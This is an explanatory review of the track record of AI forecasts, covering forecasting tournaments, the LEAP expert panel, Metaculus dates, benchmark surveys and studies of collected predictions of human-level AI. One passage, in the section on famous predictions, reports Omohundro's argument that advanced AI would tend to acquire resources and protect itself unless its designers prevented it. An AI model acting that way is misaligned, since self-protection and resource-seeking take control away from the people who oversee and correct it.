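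The superforecasters seem to have followed AI less closely than the experts did. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, even though a model reached 50.3% around the time they answered. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better at first simply because they heard about the new result in time.

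Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecast, but there was no evidence that even the median beat extending the trend.

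The same participants who underestimated AI's test results were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

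Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views about risks to humanity by 2100, so the tournament gives no good reason to favour either the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones. A clearer difference may appear in 2030, when the organisers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

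### The LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in 2025 and is due to survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's uncertainty.

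Some of the panel's short-range forecasts already look too low. In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

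A reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest. The forecast was still too low, because the question resolves to the highest score, which the institute says will be 33% or more.

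In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success on METR's test by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which was above the public's median and most of the way from the baseline to the other two.

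The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for a horizon of eight hours at 80% success, and superforecasters gave 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that this measure doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, 3.1 hours would grow to eight in just under six months, by about November 2026. The experts' date requires a sharp slowdown. They may have had reasons to expect one, such as the small number of long tasks on the test.

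LEAP has also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters.

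In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes whether part of the test measures a model's own judgement. On some questions, the forecaster sees the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the event, so a model can score well by copying the price. Of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August 2026, Dominus found that 442 did worse than the price and none clearly beat it. Good scores on those questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can make its own judgements.

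### The panel's long-range estimate

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. For this question, it defined this as a system on sale to the public that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

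The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

People who quote "2050" often leave out the condition. An expert who held exactly these median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. If that chance rose in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, it would reach 50% in about 2057. These estimates are rough, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

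The panel's earlier results caused a dispute about wording. One question asked people to predict how panellists would later vote on which of several scenarios had come closest to what happened, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to vote for "rapid". They would correctly answer 25% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance. The institute corrected its wording. The question about general intelligence also depends on the panel's votes, but it asks for the probability of a majority vote, so the 80% is a probability.

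### How Metaculus dates for general AI moved

Metaculus has two often-quoted questions about general AI. One concerns a "weakly general" system, and the other has stricter conditions that include a robotics task. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on such questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even when the conditions included robotics, which implies a date of around 2030.

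On 26 July 2026 the site's question list showed August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stricter one. If "five years" is taken exactly, the stricter date had moved about two years later while scores on hard tests were rising quickly. Because five years is a round number, it is safer to conclude only that the date had not come closer. The robotics condition may explain why, since most of the tests on which models improved fastest involve only a computer.

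The crowd that predicted these dates has a good record on AI test scores, but only for questions a year or two ahead. Nobody can score either date yet, and Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration.

### Are forecasters now too cautious?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The MATH, MMLU and Olympiad results support this claim. Other things have often happened more slowly than forecast.

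Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for this kind of bias in the forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. For each resolved question, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the true answer fell. If the crowd has no bias, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. They did so when he put all the questions together, but not when he separated them by subject:

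- The crowd underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.
- It overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- It slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out in the total. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the true answer falling below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

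Some of these questions measured AI progress poorly. One was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about the number of papers published in six months, which depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results therefore don't show that people still overestimate AI's economic effects.

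Prieto also found that the crowd only narrowly beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. In a wider analysis of its AI questions, Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, though Prieto notes that they were less accurate than its forecasts on other subjects.

A survey about 2025 gives newer evidence. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were much bolder than the LEAP experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

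| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
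| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too cautious on two. Some of them had help from the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% before the survey closed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall on SWE-bench, but OpenAI later found flawed checks in many of the hardest problems, which makes that explanation more likely.

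Forecasters were too cautious about revenue as well as benchmarks, and their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

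Forecasters who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for the year ahead than other forecasters did, but their overall accuracy was about the same.

Some bold forecasts for 2025 failed. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved as "no". *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

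Excessive caution has again been a problem in 2026 for at least one experienced forecaster. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. The author scored ten other forecasts five months before the end of the year. Scoring this early tends to expose only the forecasts that were too cautious.

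### Self-driving cars, radiology and office work

The best-known forecasts that were too bold are about using AI in ordinary work. In April 2019 Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year, though Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The basic capability existed in one place, but a service on the scale Musk described would also have needed to handle rare and dangerous situations in many cities and satisfy their regulators.

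In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Programs have since matched radiologists at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists, whose work also includes comparing scans with a patient's history, advising other doctors and carrying out procedures. Hinton was partly right about reading images, but wrong to conclude that the profession would need no new members in that time.

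Forecasts about AI agents in offices are harder to score. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. He said only that this might happen, and nobody defined a material change. The jump in AI companies' revenue shows that customers were paying for the technology, but not how much more those customers produced.

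These remarks by Musk, Hinton and Altman are famous and came without probabilities, so they are weaker evidence about forecasters than the contests. They are consistent with the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which the laundry-folding robot was the only one of six milestones to miss its date. They also suggest why good benchmark forecasts may not carry over to daily work. A benchmark score can rise as soon as someone releases a better model, but a hospital or taxi service also has to change its equipment, rules and staff.

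The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, makes predictions about research, business and politics. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, according to its own *The Calls We Got Right*. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. Its successes include a 2020 forecast that transformers, the type of network behind language models, would take over in computer vision. In 2024 it predicted that an openly available model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and one did within three months.

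The report grades its own forecasts, sometimes generously. It had predicted more than $100 million of investment in organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It counted this as a hit because Anthropic raised $450 million, although Anthropic also builds and sells some of the most advanced models. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so a success rate of 48% cannot show whether they were well calibrated. Most of the successes it lists were predictions that something would happen within a year, and a miss on such a prediction means the forecaster was too bold.

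## Studies of collected AI predictions and why they disagree

Contests can score forecasts of next year's test results, but it is too early to score most forecasts of human-level AI. Researchers have therefore collected these forecasts and looked for other signs of whether to trust them, such as how much they disagree. The best-known study of this kind is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

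### What the dated predictions had in common

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and compiled the database of 257 predictions, which go back to the 1950s. Armstrong turned each of the 95 dated ones into a single year for human-level AI:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
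- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster dated only a machine below or above human level, he used that date unadjusted, because the set contained about as many of one kind as of the other.

These rules can assign different dates to predictions that mean the same thing. In an example from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, one person says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions fifty years apart.

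The dates varied so much that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose dates near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off to be proved wrong during their current careers. The cluster fits this explanation but is not evidence of anyone's motives.

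Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and in only 12 of these was the predicted arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The idea also implies that older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

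Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were similar to those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. The inference is weak because only predictions with short enough waiting times could have failed by 2012. A 1970 prediction of AI in 2070 would not be among them, even if its author had reasoned badly.

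### The mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts predicted no differently from non-experts. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead. However, they had not separated the expert predictions from the non-expert ones.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the problem to a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the entries. That entry seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. Exactly 62 predictions had it.

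The longer account in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* shows how odd the resulting groups were. The experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were in both groups because each had made more than one prediction. Sotala (2016), also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

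The cluster of 34 predictions doesn't depend on the labels, so it survives the correction. Armstrong then made a new comparison, using groups that AI Impacts had sorted by field. The table gives his percentages, along with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
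| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. That is clear for the researchers working on general intelligence, but much less so for other AI researchers, almost as many of whom chose dates more than 75 years away. The median dates also come from only 13 general-intelligence researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

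The differences do not show who is right. People who specialise in general intelligence may know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected early success.

### Whose predictions were in the collection

AI Impacts edited the 95 predictions down to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, predictions that were not really about general AI, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years. It also added a few that were missing. When Muehlhauser looked at who had made the remaining 65, he found that 46 came from three groups:

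| Group | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists of the 1990s who mostly knew each other through mailing lists | 18 |
| People whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |

The futurists had discussed the subject for years, so their 18 predictions are not 18 independent opinions. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a leading mathematician and a historian. But most of his interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. MIRI also commissioned the search for predictions, and the searchers probably collected the ones that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser thinks people from another network, such as machine learning researchers, might have collected a rather different set, and he found several suitable predictions that were missing from the collection.

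Even a perfect search would find only the predictions that people chose to publish. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 25 years and 70 expect it later. If half of the first group publish a date but only a tenth of the second group do, readers will see 15 early dates and 7 late ones. About two thirds of the published dates will then be early, although only 30% of the researchers expect AI that soon. Selective publication could therefore produce a cluster of predictions around twenty years even if no individual were biased.

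AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar people to see whether the choice of what to publish makes predicted dates too early. About half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this choice makes dates less than a decade too early, and that optimists' tendency to enter the field adds around two decades to that error.

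Applying both corrections to the collection's median of 2037 would move it to about 2060. That looked reasonable in 2016, when AI Impacts' own survey gave 2061. By 2023 the survey's date had moved to 2047, closer to the uncorrected median, and the next survey's date was earlier still. Nobody knows yet which date is closest to the truth, but the predictions evidently needed correcting for more than these two biases.

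The collection also provides little evidence about whether forecasters learned from earlier failures. Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times, but most were made within twenty years of each other. The clearest difference is that all six predictions from before 1980 gave waits below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below it, all six would do so about once in 64 times.

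### How much hype there really was

People often argue that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because the field has gone through repeated waves of hype. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI partly to check this argument. He concluded that the hype about human-level machines was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out to be harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

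But Muehlhauser also found that later writers often exaggerate the hype, for example by quoting Simon but leaving out what he said about economics, or by relying on the *Life* article. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems. If he is right, the record contains only one large wave of failed optimism about human-level AI, led by a few founders. That wave is a good reason to distrust confident claims based on early demonstrations, but it doesn't establish a pattern for correcting every later forecast.

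Muehlhauser calls his study incomplete and unsystematic. He relied partly on conflicting histories, and he had no survey from before 1972 of what ordinary researchers believed.

### Why expert knowledge may not help with dates

The spreadsheet error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical reasons for expecting experts to predict AI badly. The two drew on psychological research on when expert judgement works. Experts tend to do well at repeated tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and above all when they get quick feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain knows the next day whether it came, and can learn from thousands of such forecasts.

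Predicting the first human-level machine offers almost none of the conditions that favour good expert judgement. The event can happen only once, nobody has seen such a machine, and forecasters may retire or die before they find out whether they were right. The only clearly favourable condition on Armstrong and Sotala's list is that people expect some errors. Disagreement among experts is another reason for caution, because if experts with similar training reach opposite conclusions, their training probably did not produce those conclusions.

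Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters can partly make up for the lack of feedback by breaking the problem into parts, building explicit models, and testing their judgement with short-range predictions. In many fields, a simple formula built from an expert's own criteria predicts better than the expert does. Few forecasters in the collection had tried any of these methods, and some openly relied on their feelings. The contests held since 2021 supply some feedback, but only on narrower, shorter-range questions.

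For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging the argument without knowing who made it. If that is impossible, they suggest asking whether the argument would seem as convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which requires a new and unexpected idea. People can often predict grind fairly well. Video games take a lot of creative work, for example, yet the release dates studios announce are often too early but seldom absurdly so. Moore's law is an extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers add up to a smooth curve.

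The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, although they know exactly what a proof would have to show. If human-level AI needs new insights, forecasters are worse off, because they don't know what is missing. They could be more confident if any one of several possible insights would be enough, but they would need evidence for that too.

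A forecast that assumes steady work will be enough to produce a technology is only as good as the argument for that assumption. Armstrong and Sotala thought the argument was unusually strong for plans to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, because researchers can list the required improvements in scanning, modelling and computing.

They also proposed checking forecasts that extend a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law seems to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Robin Hanson's model, which predicted another technological revolution from the timing of earlier ones, including the industrial revolution, does worse on this test because it conflicts with many plausible views about which events in history were accidents.

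The distinction between grind and insight is useful but less sharp than it looks. One new idea is unpredictable, but thousands of researchers working on a problem may produce ideas at a fairly steady rate. Ho and colleagues measured a rapid fall in the computing needed for a given language-model result, which came from better methods rather than better hardware. A forecaster in 2012 could not have named those methods, but might have predicted that methods would keep improving. Forecasting from the overall rate fails if human-level AI depends on one particular idea that nobody has had.

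### Lessons from five famous predictions

In 2014 Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions*, which studies five cases in detail. One is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. The organisers were among the best-qualified people in the world and had seen computers improve quickly, but they were far too confident.

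The second case is Dreyfus's attack on early AI. Muehlhauser lists the 2014 paper among the sources that largely side with Dreyfus. Dreyfus was not an AI researcher, so his success supports judging arguments separately from their authors' status. The third case is Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. An explicit trend helped him predict hardware, but he still graded himself far more generously than outside raters did.

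The remaining cases are harder to score. Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding, so it yields few testable forecasts. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. His claim works better as a warning about what some designs might do than as a prediction about all of them.

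The three men concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models beat unaided judgement, and that all kinds of AI prediction need more uncertainty. Five famous cases cannot show how common these faults are, because predictions often become famous for being badly wrong or unusually bold.

### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Researchers who study technology forecasts in general have an advantage, because many of the forecasts can now be checked. In 2013 Shannon Fye and three colleagues published *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*. They compared nine features of old forecasts and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

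Forecasts made by consulting experts included the most events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted timing most accurately.

Fye and her colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is evidence against the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. However, most of the forecasts were about specific products and capabilities, which are easier to define than human-level AI.

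Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in cost and performance. Forecasts that depended on cheaper computing therefore did well in the same decades that forecasts of thinking machines failed.

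### Disagreements about how history works

*Making AI Inevitable*, a historical study by Fisher and Severini, argues that AI forecasters' main disputes about whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are less about the technology than about how history works. It calls people who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and the rest "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

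Anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it?
2. How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

Disputes about growth curves show why the third question is hard to settle. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks such growth always flattens into an S-curve. Someone with only the first few measurements could hardly tell the two apart, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If something starts at 1 and doubles at each step, it reaches 8 after three steps and 64 after six. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100 reaches about 7.5 after three steps and 39 after six.

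Forecasters who expect growth to level off can still misjudge where it will do so. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at 92%.

They also cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so steady progress requires ever more research effort. Skeptics can treat this as a sign that progress will stagnate, while transformationalists can reply that AI might supply the extra effort.

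Fisher and Severini, like AI Impacts and Muehlhauser, worry about who is in the sample. They point out that about 68% of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences its creators ran. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys instead, but if the respondents had already absorbed ideas like Kurzweil's, the surveys would not have been an independent source.

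Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that reach back to the Big Bang or forward for centuries. But they go too far in suggesting that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon must believe in continued exponential progress. Steady progress would be enough if current systems are already close, and researchers can look at test results for evidence of how close they are.

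They recommend that governments consult more philosophers, historians and political theorists, and that academics stop dismissing questions about the long-term future. They also warn that believing AI is inevitable can help make it so, since companies and states that believe this will race to build it first.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

In their 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues agree that people with the same training and the same data often reach very different conclusions. But they trace much of the disagreement to three questions, and for two of them they can say what evidence would help:

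| Question | Main positions | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will larger versions of current systems be enough? | Yes, with modest improvements; or no, because AI needs new approaches | How well systems that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long problems |
| How quickly would such systems change the economy? | Quickly, because capable AI could remove obstacles to its own use; or slowly, because of regulation, reorganisation and physical equipment | Hard to obtain before much more capable systems exist |
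| How quickly would AI improve after reaching human level? | Within months or less; over several years; or over a decade or more | How much AI research AI systems do, and whether this speeds up the results |

The first question is close to the older one about grind and insight. The second depends on history, much as Fisher and Severini would expect. American factories took two to four decades to become noticeably more productive after adopting electricity, but software spreads much faster than electric motors. People's own impressions of productivity are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower.

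Sarma and colleagues mention the tendency to predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, but they caution that this finding comes from a limited dataset. Their main finding is that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It probably does so less than they think, because the people behind all three have seen the same new AI systems and read much of the same research.

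They also name unclear definitions as a cause of disagreement, and their own review contains an example. AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task, but one passage in the review describes that question using Müller and Bostrom's much easier standard of "most human professions".

Many of their recommendations would supply what Armstrong and Sotala found missing in 2012. They want more forecasts of intermediate milestones, so that forecasters get feedback sooner. They also want outsiders to test the assumptions of influential models and compare the results with what happens, and forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. Like Fisher and Severini, they would bring in other disciplines, and they mention historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists.

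They recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date, and decide in advance which events should prompt a change of plan. Their examples include an AI system completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They add that if the shortest forecasts are right, governments may have too little time to wait for such signs before acting.
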